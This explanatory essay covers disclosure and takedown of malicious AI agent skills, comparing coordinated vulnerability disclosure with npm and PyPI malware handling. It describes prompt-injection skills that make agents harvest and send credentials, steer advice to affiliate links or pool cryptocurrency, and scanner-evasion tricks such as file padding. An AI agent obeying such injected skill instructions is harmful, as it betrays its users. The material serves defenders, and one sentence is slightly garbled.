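# Security disclosure for AI agent ecosystems and the handling of malicious skills

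## Agent skills and how security problems are usually reported

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as reading files, running commands, and sending messages. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms. Anyone can write a skill and offer it through a registry, a public site where people find or install skills. Some registries host the files, while others only index files stored elsewhere, mostly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The account that uploads a skill is its publisher.

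Some skill publishers upload malware. Whoever finds it has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to say in public. Security researchers call this disclosure, and they had debated it for decades before the first skills appeared in October 2025. People who deal with malicious skills borrow from two procedures that came out of that debate, one for accidental flaws in legitimate software and one for malware in public package collections.

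### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header that must give a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, in any form the writer likes. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents, templates and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the open format, and OpenAI's and Google's coding agents also read it. *Agent Skills*, Microsoft's guide for people who build agents with its tools, presents reuse across products as one of the selling points.

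Agents load skills in stages to save room in the model's working memory. At start-up, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads all of SKILL.md. It opens the other files, including scripts, only when the task requires them. Attackers have more reason to keep the description clean than any other part of a skill, so users who read only the description before installing may miss malicious content elsewhere.

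*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill named math-calculator, whose description promises arithmetic. Line 32 of its script opens a reverse shell, a connection from the user's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. The script doesn't need to break in, because an agent normally runs under the account of the person who started it, and the operating system gives any script the agent launches the same rights. Those rights include access to the person's documents, saved passwords and cloud keys. Liu and colleagues report that installing a skill typically grants these rights with little scrutiny or confirmation. The skill's header also has an experimental field where the publisher can list tools that count as approved in advance.

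A skill can also be malicious without containing code. For example, a few sentences in SKILL.md can instruct the agent to collect credentials and send them to an outside server. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

A skill is a set of files that an agent reads and runs on the user's own machine. Skills are easy to confuse with Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, another common way to give an agent new abilities, but an MCP server is a separate program that the agent calls through a standard protocol, often on a machine that someone else administers.

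A bad skill may be vulnerable, meaning that it contains an honest mistake an attacker could exploit, or malicious, meaning that someone wrote or altered it to harm the people who install it. The two can look alike from outside. A script that reads passwords out of a machine's settings may be doing its job or stealing them, and an earlier survey that flagged risky patterns in 26.1% of skills could not distinguish between the two. Liu and colleagues tried to do so by running the code. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries and picked out 4,287 that matched suspicious patterns. They ran those in isolated containers stocked with fake keys, then reviewed by hand the 762 that set off an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries held at least that many malicious skills, but there may have been more among the 94,093 that were not run. The count also leaves out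 ClawHub, which had its own malware campaign that January and February. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawHub as the main open registry for skills in this format.

### The argument over software flaws

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told only the vendor, the company that made the software. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) describes how, from 1988, finders could send their reports to CERT, a clearing house that verified them, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix existed. Because CERT waited for the fix, vendors could take as long as they liked, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

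Researchers reacted with full disclosure. They posted what they had found on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with code to demonstrate the attack, and vendors rushed to respond. Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the vendors' case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. A series of worms, programs that spread by themselves between machines, had just done billions of dollars of damage. Culp pointed out that the worms copied published attack techniques, in some cases down to the file names. He argued that administrators need the patch and can apply it without knowing how the attack works.

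Culp also noted that patches had been out for as much as a year before the worms hit, and that few people had installed them. This counts against the idea that publicity makes users protect themselves, but not against the claim that it makes vendors write patches, which mattered most to Schneier. He used the term "window of exposure" for the danger from a flaw plotted over time, which rises as more people learn of the flaw and falls as users patch. The aim is to keep the area under that curve small. Secrecy keeps the danger lower but may prolong it for years, while publication raises the danger but shortens it if the vendor responds. Neither Culp nor Schneier offered figures to show which approach produces the smaller area.

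Culp and Schneier agreed more in practice than the titles of their essays suggest. Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor first and publish when the patch was ready. Schneier also favoured advance notice, and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. But he wanted the researcher to set a publication date a few weeks away and stick to it, whereas Culp's rules would let a vendor delay publication indefinitely by not finishing its patch.

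Coordinated disclosure is the compromise that became standard. The finder first tells whoever can fix the problem, then publishes later, on an agreed or announced date. The private period in between is called the embargo. Many people still call the practice "responsible disclosure", an older name that Microsoft later asked the industry to drop. When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator may help. The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the coordinator's work as gathering information from finders, sharing it with those who have to act, and telling the public about the flaw and its remedy.

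The best-known disclosure deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the private report to release a patch. If it does, the team waits 30 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users have time to install it. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor is within two weeks of finishing one. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline shrinks to 7 days, because keeping the details secret then protects users much less.

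Google's researchers adopted deadlines after letting vendors set the timing for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). With the deadline in force, only 95 of 2,131 flaws had gone public without a patch by July 2025. This is good evidence that vendors can meet a fixed date when they have to. It is weaker evidence about how vendors treat reports from less famous researchers, because some vendors have moved Project Zero's reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, as Google Project Zero acknowledges.

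Under the embargo, companies that build on the flawed software learn of the problem late, because the team generally refuses to share its reports with third parties. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets to be an insider. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial meant to help with the delay. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline, but withholds the technical details.

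All these parties need a common name for the vulnerability they are discussing, and the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier provides one. It is a public catalogue number made up of a year and a serial number. Vendors include it in the advisory, the published notice of a security problem, and software tools use it to look up which versions of a program are affected.

### One flaw, from private report to advisory

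CVE-2025-55182 was a flaw in React, a popular library for building web pages, that let anyone run code of their choosing on an affected server by sending it a single crafted web request, without a password. The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it privately on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding such flaws. Meta's security staff confirmed the report the next day and started on a fix with the React team (React, 2025).

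The React team had the fix on 1 December. For the next two days they shared it only with hosting companies and with open-source projects that build on React, which tested it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team published the patched versions and the advisory together. In the advisory they rated the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the usual severity scale, listed the affected and safe versions, and urged users to upgrade at once. They held back the technical details until the fix had spread.

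Davidson (2025) noted in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that a working public attack was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement, and he released his own a few hours later. Attackers study patches to learn what was wrong, so Google Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equal to public disclosure. The embargo kept the details private for the four days before the patch came out, while the developers built the fix and the hosting companies prepared. After that, safety depended on how fast users upgraded.

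Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw seldom helps attackers much, because a single flaw is usually one part of a longer attack and the rest takes skill to build. That argument does not apply well to the React flaw, because attackers needed almost nothing else.

Next.js, a web framework built on React, had its own number, CVE-2025-66478, for the same flaw. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* reports that this number was merged into CVE-2025-55182. Without the merger, defenders could have counted one flaw twice.

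### How npm and PyPI handle malware

Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers have been planting malware in these registries for years.

On one help page, npm asks people who find a flaw in a package to write to its maintainers, preferably in private, and people who find malware to use a "Report malware" link, which goes to npm's own security team. The team confirms the report, removes the package, puts a placeholder under its name and publishes an advisory. It also considers whether to ban the account. The process doesn't include warning the maintainer, who may well be the attacker.

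So reports are still made privately, as in coordinated disclosure, but malicious code is removed rather than patched, and removal is quick. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced a similar button to replace email reports. In its review of the following year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports. Its staff dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days, whereas Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to release a patch.

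Acting quickly risks deleting something harmless, and deletion on PyPI is close to irreversible. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a step short of deletion. An administrator can block normal installation of a project and prevent its owner from changing it. After investigating, the administrator either restores the project or deletes it. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and restored one, whose owner had obfuscated its code in violation of the site's rules and then corrected this. By that record, false alarms rarely led to quarantine. PyPI has since automated part of the process, so reports from trusted researchers can trigger a quarantine even when no administrator is available.

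Public notice comes last, usually without a CVE number, because malware is not eligible for the process that assigns these numbers. GitHub (2022) explained this when it began publishing its own malware advisories after each removal from npm. Malware notices carry other identifiers, with prefixes such as MAL or PYSEC, and software tools can still look them up. For example, Dependabot, GitHub's service for checking the packages a project depends on, matches projects against these notices. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) describes the resulting alerts as separate from those based on CVE numbers.

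GitHub also publishes the two kinds of advisory differently. For a flaw, human reviewers check the affected versions and the severity before the advisory appears. Malware advisories go out automatically because waiting days for review would favour the attacker, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. This means a false report could label a legitimate package as malware, and the shared database that supplies many of GitHub's reports has a folder of withdrawn ones. GitHub's engineers therefore halt any import that is much larger than expected, record where each entry came from, and can reverse a whole batch at once.

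### One malicious package, from upload to notice

The package aiocpa, used by programmers who handle payments through a service called Crypto Pay, illustrates the routine. According to PyPI's *Malware Package Analysis* (2024), an account named VoVcHiC created the project on 1 September 2024 and published twelve clean releases over the next eleven weeks. The thirteenth, published at 18:04 UTC on 20 November, contained a few lines of malicious code that sent users' Crypto Pay credentials to a Telegram bot. The lines were hidden under 50 layers of obfuscation, and the project's public source code on GitHub did not contain them.

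Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs reported the package to PyPI at 16:18 on 21 November, with a link to the offending code. PyPI's staff began investigating at about 18:15 and quarantined the project at 18:29, a little over two hours after the report and a little over a day after the upload. They spent the next day analyzing the code and later removed the project. On 25 November they published their analysis with a list of indicators of compromise (traces that show a machine may have been attacked), including the Telegram bot's address. OSV's advisory, *aiocpa 0.1.13 contains credential harvesting code* (2024), came out the same day. PyPI had no safe version to recommend, so it told users to check how they had used the package and to consider alternatives.

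In that case the publisher was the attacker. In other cases the attacker hijacks an honest project, as happened on 24 March 2026 to litellm, a Python package that connects programs to language models. Someone used a stolen access token to upload two poisoned versions. An engineer at the company FutureSearch traced a frozen laptop to one of them. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* records an email to PyPI at 11:58 UTC, another to the maintainers at 12:00, and a public warning at 12:02, while the package was still up. PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times during the two and a half hours they were available.

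This time the package had an honest maintainer, and PyPI's staff worked with the litellm team to replace tokens and remove the bad releases. The advisory appeared that afternoon, and Schaumann (2026) forwarded the full text to a security mailing list the next day in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. The advisory lists the two versions, the kinds of data the code collected and the server that received them. It also advises anyone who ran the package to assume that the credentials within its reach have leaked, and to replace them. The React team had no need to give this advice in their advisory, but it is necessary here because deleting the package does not recover the keys it has already sent.

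### Which routine fits a skill

A skill resembles a software package in that a stranger uploads it, a registry lists it, and a user installs and runs it. If skills are handled the same way, a malicious one should be reported to the registry and removed, as the PyPI package aiocpa was, and a vulnerable one should be reported privately to its publisher.

npm and PyPI hold the files they list and can withdraw them, but the two registries that Liu and colleagues studied mostly index files on GitHub, and neither vets what it lists. Part of a skill's harm may also lie in plain English sentences rather than code. When the researchers reported 157 malicious skills, the registries' maintainers removed all of them, much as PyPI would have. Yet the researchers called the process "responsible disclosure", the old name for the routine that ends in a patch. Someone who finds a malicious skill has to choose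 between reporting it under an embargo, with a fix and an agreed date at the end, and seeking its removal as quickly as possible, with public notice to follow.

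## Why a malicious skill cannot be handled like a software flaw

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the vendor is honest, that a patch will solve the problem, that attackers probably do not know about it yet, and that users who install the patch will be safe. These assumptions were reasonable when Lachlan Davidson reported the React flaw, but all four are false for a skill built as an attack.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) describes a software vulnerability as an exploitable and "likely unintended" feature. Malware is software that adversaries use to compromise a system, and it need not exploit a vulnerability. A malicious skill seldom needs to exploit one because it already has the user's privileges, and every part of it works as its publisher intended.

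### Where the assumptions break down

An embargo gives the vendor, who usually knows the product best and wants it fixed, time to act before a flaw becomes public. When the publisher is the attacker, a private report only warns the attacker that someone has noticed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes publishers on ClawHub who kept their payloads behind text-sharing pages so that they could change a payload without touching the published skill. Such a publisher could respond to a private report by swapping in something harmless until the registry's staff had looked. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests, for example, reporting anonymously or through a coordinator when a vendor threatens to sue, but this advice doesn't address vendors who are running the attack.

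A malicious skill also has no flaw to patch, because the harmful part is the reason the skill exists. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub for *MalSkillBench*. In 607 of them, an ordinary-looking task came with an instruction to first install a required program, which was fake. Removing that instruction might leave a working skill, but nobody would have reason to trust the publisher's next version. The registry therefore removes the skill, which protects people who have not installed it yet, but installed copies keep running until somebody finds and deletes them.

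Keeping a software flaw secret gives defenders time to act before attackers find it, but a malicious skill comes from an attacker who knew what it did before anyone else found it. CERT/CC considers an embargo "effectively moot" once there is evidence that a flaw is being exploited, and says everyone involved should then be ready to publish whatever advice they have. A malicious skill is in that state from the day it is uploaded. Project Zero allows a week of silence for a flaw under attack, which can still make sense when a patch is on the way and publication might attract more attackers. No patch is coming for a malicious skill, and other criminals gain little from learning that a particular skill steals passwords.

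Some reasons for withholding information still apply to malicious skills. Staff at the registry and hosting companies may want a little time to save evidence and shut down the attacker's servers, although people disagree about whether to leave users unwarned in the meantime. Researchers may also withhold the malware itself, as Liu and colleagues do by releasing full samples only on request. Publicity does not guarantee removal. The software security company JFrog publicly described a malicious skill called omnicogg in March 2026, but Unit 42 found it still available for download in mid-May.

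The last assumption, that updating makes users safe, does not hold for malicious skills. Patching a React server made it safe from that flaw, provided nobody had already broken in. Deleting a malicious skill does not recover stolen passwords and keys, which the thief may pass to attackers who had nothing to do with the skill. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a criminal group, tracked as UNC6780, that used poisoned packages to collect credentials and then sold them or worked with ransomware and extortion gangs.

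The skill can also make changes that persist after it runs. Unit 42 describes skills that posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled task, which kept the machine in contact with the attacker's server even after the user removed the skill. Guo and colleagues found a skill called project-init that wrote a command into the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The command made the agent fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

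Updating promptly can itself install malicious code. Some people who updated litellm on 24 March 2026 got a poisoned release. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) recommends an npm setting that refuses releases less than three days old, because most malicious packages are listed in the public database within that time. The React team, by contrast, told its users to upgrade at once. Each recommendation is sound for the problem it addresses, but a user who does not know which problem a new release involves cannot tell which to follow.

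### Why intent matters, and how people infer it

A finder who mistakes an honest error for an attack may get a legitimate skill deleted and its publisher banned. If the skill is malicious and the finder reports it to the publisher as a bug, the report warns the attacker. The finder therefore has to judge the publisher's intent before sending the first message, often with little evidence beyond the skill's files.

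A skill's files give only indirect evidence of whether it is malicious. The detection system in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) wrongly classed a harmless skill called research-lookup as malicious. The skill's setup instructions included a command that downloads a script and runs it in one step, and the skill used an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. The command was part of the vendor's documented setup, and the skill needed the key to do its job. Yet *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) lists the same kind of one-line command among the usual methods of malicious installers.

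The difference is how well the actions fit the advertised task. Guo and colleagues call maliciousness in a skill "usually a semantic relationship", meaning that a rule can seldom detect it by matching a single line. A finder can ask where the downloaded script comes from, where the key goes, and whether the description mentions either. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) similarly advises scanner developers to check whether a flagged operation serves the skill's purpose, and to treat anything the scanner could not inspect as uncertainty rather than evidence of malice.

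I that last rule needs an exception, omnicogg supplies it.

The publisher of one malicious skill put the malicious command at the top of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, enough to make many scanners skip the file. An honest publisher has no reason to do that. Concealment is probably the best single sign of intent. All 82 hidden malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* paired a harmless cover story with a covert payload, though this is partly true by definition because the skills were classed as hidden.

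Undeclared behaviour is weaker evidence of malice. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) compared what 49,943 skills declared with what they did, and used a classifier to infer why the two differed. For 57.9% of the skills, the recommended response was to update the documentation. Only 5.0% showed the multi-stage attack patterns that called for mandatory security review. The classifier still labelled 8.8% malicious, far more than the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The samples differ, and Liu and colleagues ran only a small part of theirs, but the gap is so wide that the classifier probably mistook many careless skills for malicious ones.

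Intent is hardest to judge when the attack is written in plain language, because there may be no faulty code. PyPI asks people who use the malware form described in *Reporting a security issue* to link to the problematic lines. In a skill, those lines may be an English sentence that tells the agent which product to recommend or what to leave out of its answer, and the same sentence could be innocent in another skill.

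Guo and colleagues measured how much harder malicious skills are to identify when the attack consists only of plain-language instructions. They had a language model write malicious skills disguised as harmless ones, then ran each in a monitored container. A typical code attack left seven matching traces, such as a file access or a connection to a particular server. The plain-language attacks left no such traces, so the researchers had a second language model judge the agent's replies. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, caught 99.2% of the code attacks but 74.8% of the plain-language ones, and only 35.8% of the plain-language attacks that inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers. Sentry's scanner, at its fullest setting, caught 97.6% of the plain-language attacks but also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular skills that the researchers assumed were harmless.

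Only 12 of the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub targeted the agent's goals or instructions instead of the machine. But two accounts had published 569 of the 703, so the sample mostly reflects the habits of very few people. Someone who finds such a skill has to argue that it is malicious by quoting the instruction, comparing it with the advertised task, and recording what an agent did when it followed the instruction.

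A registry can remove a skill without determining the publisher's motives. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which keeps a public database of malicious packages, defines them mainly by effect. In OpenSSF's *Malicious Packages* (2023), a package must meet two conditions to count as malicious. First, using it would require incident response (finding out what an intruder did and repairing the damage), or it leaks an identifier that helps an attacker carry out a later attack. Second, it breaks the registry's terms or reasonably requires removal.

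This definition does not help a finder decide whether to write to the publisher. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) sorted 182,699 records of skills by what their sources could support, and labelled 8,779 malicious, 1,451 vulnerable and 29,840 uncertain. Uncertain records outnumber malicious ones by more than three to one, so finders will often have to choose whom to contact first without knowing whether a skill is malicious. The registry is the safer default because a finder cannot take back a message sent to an attacker. If the publisher turns out to be honest, the registry's staff can pass the report on, much as PyPI's administrators wrote to more than 20 project owners who had broken its rules and explained how to comply.

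### Whom to tell in the hard cases

Suppose a skill that summarizes web pages passes each page's title straight into a shell command. A hostile page could then run commands on the user's machine, but the publisher meant no harm and can fix the script. This is a vulnerable skill, and the ordinary disclosure process fits it. The finder should tell the publisher first, in private, and give a date for publication. This can be difficult when the publisher is only an account name. CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive after two weeks of silence if an agreed date has passed, or after six weeks if the two sides never set one. The finder may then publish the flaw or bring in a coordinator. For a skill, the obvious step before publishing is to contact the registry.

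When an attacker takes over an honest publisher's account, the publisher is a victim and also the person best placed to repair the skill, but messages sent through the account may reach the attacker. The finder should therefore tell the registry first, so that its staff can block the bad version, and then contact the publisher another way. FutureSearch's engineer followed that order with litellm. Attackers also poisoned the npm package axios in March 2026, after its maintainer's account was compromised.

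Unlike a skill built as an attack, a hijacked skill has a clean version to go back to. It may also qualify for a CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, bar treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability but allow it for a product that someone has modified to become malicious. OpenSSF's database also covers account takeovers and lists litellm as MAL-2026-2144.

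A skill can also pass review and turn harmful later without a new upload if it tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a website. ClawSwarm, a skill on ClawHub, signs agents up to a network where they earn cryptocurrency for tasks, and has them check in every 30 minutes. According to ClawHub's *ClawSwarm* audit, the skill discloses that it connects to the network but has the agent keep following remote instructions that can change. ClawHub flagged it as suspicious with medium confidence, even though its description matched its script. Snyk, a security company, rates outside addresses that control an agent's behaviour as a medium risk.

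Neither rating is an accusation. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring malicious intent separately from what a skill can do, since a skill with harmless content can still be dangerous. For a skill like ClawSwarm, the finder should send the registry a dated copy of what the site served, because the publisher could change the site before anyone else looked. The registry can then ask the publisher to move the instructions into the package, where reviewers can read them. If the site ever serves an attack, the company hosting it must also be told, since deleting the listing would not stop agents that already have the skill from contacting the site.

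A penetration-testing skill helps a security tester break into systems whose owners have agreed to the test. It may be full of attack code, which a scanner looking for such code will flag. OpenSSF does not count offensive tools as malicious unless they run a malicious payload during installation, so the finder should check whose machine the skill attacks. If it attacks only the targets its user names, there is nothing to disclose, and the finder needs to contact the registry only if the registry has mislabelled the skill. If it also attacks the user's own machine, it is malware disguised as a testing tool, and the finder should report it to the registry at once.

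### Two skills that took no passwords

In June 2026 Unit 42 described five skills that had got past ClawHub's checks. Two of them, money-radar and letssendit, made money for their operators without stealing files or passwords. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw, the agent project that ClawHub serves, deleted all five and banned the accounts.

The first, money-radar, offered advice on brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from an outside site. Each product had an affiliate link, which earns the publisher a commission when someone signs up, and SKILL.md required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could edit the list to change what every installed copy recommended.

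The money-radar skill discloses its referral tracking in SKILL.md, but a person who asks an agent for advice does not normally open that file, and sees a recommendation that looks like expert judgement. A defender could call this advertising, since many comparison websites earn money from affiliate links. Unit 42 adds that the site had appeared earlier in campaigns that trick people into pasting malicious commands, which makes that explanation harder to believe.

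OpenSSF's definition fits the money-radar skill awkwardly. Unit 42 reports no leaked files or keys, so the definition applies only if the agent's advice counts as something whose integrity the skill damaged. Deceit about whose interests the advice served is a better ground for removal. Whoever reports the skill should tell the registry first, because the publisher profits from the steering and could swap the list for a neutral one. Users have no stolen password to replace, but they may want to review any account they opened on the agent's recommendation.

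The other skill, letssendit, had agents send SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, to the operator's wallet to launch a joke cryptocurrency called SENDIT. The token's price rose as people bought it. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy at the lowest price before allotting any tokens to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell as the price rose. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme but gives no figure for victims or losses.

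Access to money does not by itself show malicious intent. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), calls such access "not inherently malicious", and an honest investment club might also use a skill to pool its members' funds. The order of purchase counts against letssendit, because the person holding everyone's money buys first and at the lowest price.

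The registry should again hear first, but it can only stop new agents from joining. Blockchain transfers are generally irreversible, and a notice to ClawHub's users would miss the outsiders who bought the token, because they never installed a skill. The site where the token trades should therefore hear next.

| Case | First contact | Remedy | Reason for any secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill built as an attack | Registry | Removal, clean-up of machines, new credentials | Brief: to save evidence and shut down servers |
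| Vulnerable skill | Publisher | Patch, then advisory | Attackers may not know of the flaw, and users need a patch |
| Hijacked publisher account | Registry, then the publisher by a route outside the account | Return to a clean version, clean-up, new credentials | Brief: the intruder may be reading the account's messages |
| Clean skill with changeable remote instructions | Registry, with a dated copy of the site | Instructions moved into the package; removal if the site serves an attack | Brief: the publisher could alter the site before anyone checks |
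| Penetration-testing skill | Nobody, or the registry to correct a false alarm | Corrected label; removal if it attacks its own user | None, unless it attacks its own user |
| money-radar | Registry | Removal; users review choices made on its advice | Brief: the publisher could swap the product list |
| letssendit | Registry, then the site where the token trades | Removal; users stop their agents' payments | Brief: the operator could move the pooled funds |

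## Who receives a report and what they can do

A registry is the first place to report most malicious skills, but it rarely controls the whole attack. For example, a publisher might advertise a skill for reading invoices, keep its files in a GitHub repository, list it on skills.sh, a skill directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel, and upload a second copy to ClawHub. In SKILL.md, the publisher instructs the agent to fetch a setup command from a text-sharing page. The command downloads a program from a rented server, and the program sends the user's passwords to that server.

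The finder of this skill could write to both registries, GitHub, the text-sharing site, the company that rents out the server, and the maker of the agent. Each can remove something the others cannot.

### The code host, the payload host and the agent maker

GitHub can take down the repository or suspend the account that owns it. This stops new installations through skills.sh and any other index that points to the repository, but does not affect the copy on ClawHub.

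The text-sharing site can delete the page with the setup command. Every copy of the skill then fails at that step, including copies that people have installed but not yet used. If only the rented server goes down, the attacker can rent another and edit the page to point to it. The server is still worth reporting, because machines that have already run the program are sending passwords there. Neither host can delete the skill itself.

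A quick takedown can also undermine the other reports. If the text-sharing page disappears first, ClawHub's moderators will find a dead link in the skill and may see nothing wrong. The finder should therefore save dated copies of the page and the program before writing to anyone.

The agent's maker controls the software that loads the skill and could release an update that blocks it. What it can do about stolen credentials depends on where they were stored. Anthropic keeps the access tokens for remote connectors, which link its Claude models to outside services, in its own vault and deletes them when the user disconnects. Desktop extensions run locally and store their credentials on the user's device. The invented skill takes passwords from the device, so Anthropic could not cancel them.

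### Three routes into ClawHub

OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, has separate routes for malicious listings, flaws in ClawHub, and flaws in other people's skills. For malicious listings, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs signed-in users to a "Report skill" button. The button also covers misleading descriptions, impersonation, suspicious install instructions, and undeclared credentials or permissions, so a finder can use it without proving what the publisher intended. Careless reporting carries some risk because OpenClaw may act against accounts that abuse the system.

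People report flaws in ClawHub itself through a GitHub Security Advisory, which reaches the project's maintainers privately. OpenClaw's *Security* lists the parts of the service this covers, including the website, the command-line tool, logins, downloads, scanning and the handling of reports. One discovery may require both kinds of report. If a publisher padded a file until ClawHub's scanner skipped it, the finder should report the skill with the button and the scanner flaw through an advisory.

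Finders report flaws in a third-party skill to its publisher or to the source repository linked from its listing. OpenClaw does not patch other people's skills, and asks finders not to use the button or the advisories for such flaws. This is reasonable as long as the publisher answers, but ClawHub gives finders no way to take the flaw to the registry if the publisher never does. The finder could still use the button if the skill also breaks a listing rule, for example by asking for a key it does not declare. Otherwise, the finder has to look for an outside coordinator or publish the flaw.

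OpenClaw's listing rules, set out in *Acceptable Usage*, are broad. They ban obfuscated install commands, undeclared demands for private keys, and installers that download and run a script in one step without a clear way to review it. The last ban could apply to a harmless skill like research-lookup, whose setup used such a command. The rules also ban spending tools that act without clear human approval, a description that fits letssendit, the skill that pooled agents' cryptocurrency, better than most definitions of malware do.

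### Holds, hidden listings and bans

ClawHub's moderators work from a guide that is a skill, written for an agent to follow. Tessl, which runs another skill directory, carries a copy. Tessl's page for the guide shows a high risk rating from Snyk, with advice not to use the skill without reviewing it.

According to Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, staff hide a skill by confirming a report against it and choosing "hide" as the action. They can also revoke a single version, which permanently removes it and makes a safe remaining version the current one, if there is one. Revocation suits a hijacked account whose earlier releases were legitimate. Hard deletion removes the whole skill, so its page can no longer be found. The moderators' tool starts with a trial run and deletes the skill only after the moderator enters the confirmation code from that run.

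A ban applies to the whole account. It cancels the account's access tokens and hides all its skills and comments. An administrator can lift the ban, which restores the skills the ban hid but not the tokens. Banned publishers can appeal through a separate form.

OpenClaw can place a moderation hold on a listing or a publisher in severe cases that staff have not yet resolved. The affected skills may disappear from public view, and the publisher's later uploads may start out hidden. Staff can lift the hold if they confirm a false alarm. During a hold, the owner may still see diagnostics that explain what has to change, which is useful to an honest publisher and possibly to an attacker.

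Under an earlier rule, ClawHub automatically hid any skill once four different users had reported it. Users had to give a reason for each report and could have up to 20 reports open at once. Moderators could restore skills hidden by mistake.

The rule could protect people when no moderator was working. But four accounts acting together could hide a competitor's honest skill, and a malicious skill with few users might never collect four reports. OpenClaw's current rules contain no such threshold. It now uses reports to help decide what to review, and does not treat them as proof of abuse. PyPI's automatic quarantine looks better than either version because it does not wait for an administrator and relies on trusted researchers rather than any four accounts.

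OpenClaw does not promise to warn publishers before it acts on obvious abuse, which is sensible because the publisher may be the attacker. But it also sets no deadline for a moderator to look at a report, and names nobody the finder can contact if no answer comes. This is a weakness, given that ClawHub failed to respond to early reports in the malware campaign of January and February 2026.

### When the flaw is in ClawHub itself

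By default, OpenClaw does not publish flaws in ClawHub's hosted service, on the grounds that ClawHub is a cloud application. When OpenClaw's developers repair the website, every visitor gets the repaired version without installing anything.

OpenClaw makes an exception when there is evidence of real harm to users or when users need to act, for instance by replacing credentials or updating software on their own machines. Its examples of harm are confirmed exploitation, exposure of user data or secrets, and malicious content that reached users because the platform failed. OpenClaw also publishes flaws in anything that users install locally, such as ClawHub's command-line tool.

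These exceptions cover most of what a user would need to know. A scanner bug that let the invoice skill through would qualify once the skill had reached someone. But OpenClaw judges whether harm occurred, and users cannot check independently. A flaw that let outsiders replace a skill's files might leave little trace in the logs, so OpenClaw could in good faith find no evidence of harm and publish nothing. Publishing a short notice after every serious repair would take little work and would let outsiders look for damage that OpenClaw had missed.

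### Deindexing and deletion

Vercel's route for skills.sh is simpler. The site's *Contact* page directs reports about skills, and about the site itself, to Vercel's coordinated disclosure process. Anyone reporting a suspected malicious skill should include its skills.sh address. The page doesn't give a response time or name a contact person. Publishers who want their own listing corrected, hidden or redirected propose the change in a public GitHub repository.

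Vercel removes a malicious skill from skills.sh by deindexing it. This takes down the listing that shows users where to get the skill, but leaves the files in the publisher's repository. The install command names that repository, and the tool copies the files from there. In its audit in skills.sh's *vercel-skill-cli-expert* (2026), Snyk warns that the tool can install from any public repository, including those on GitHub and GitLab.

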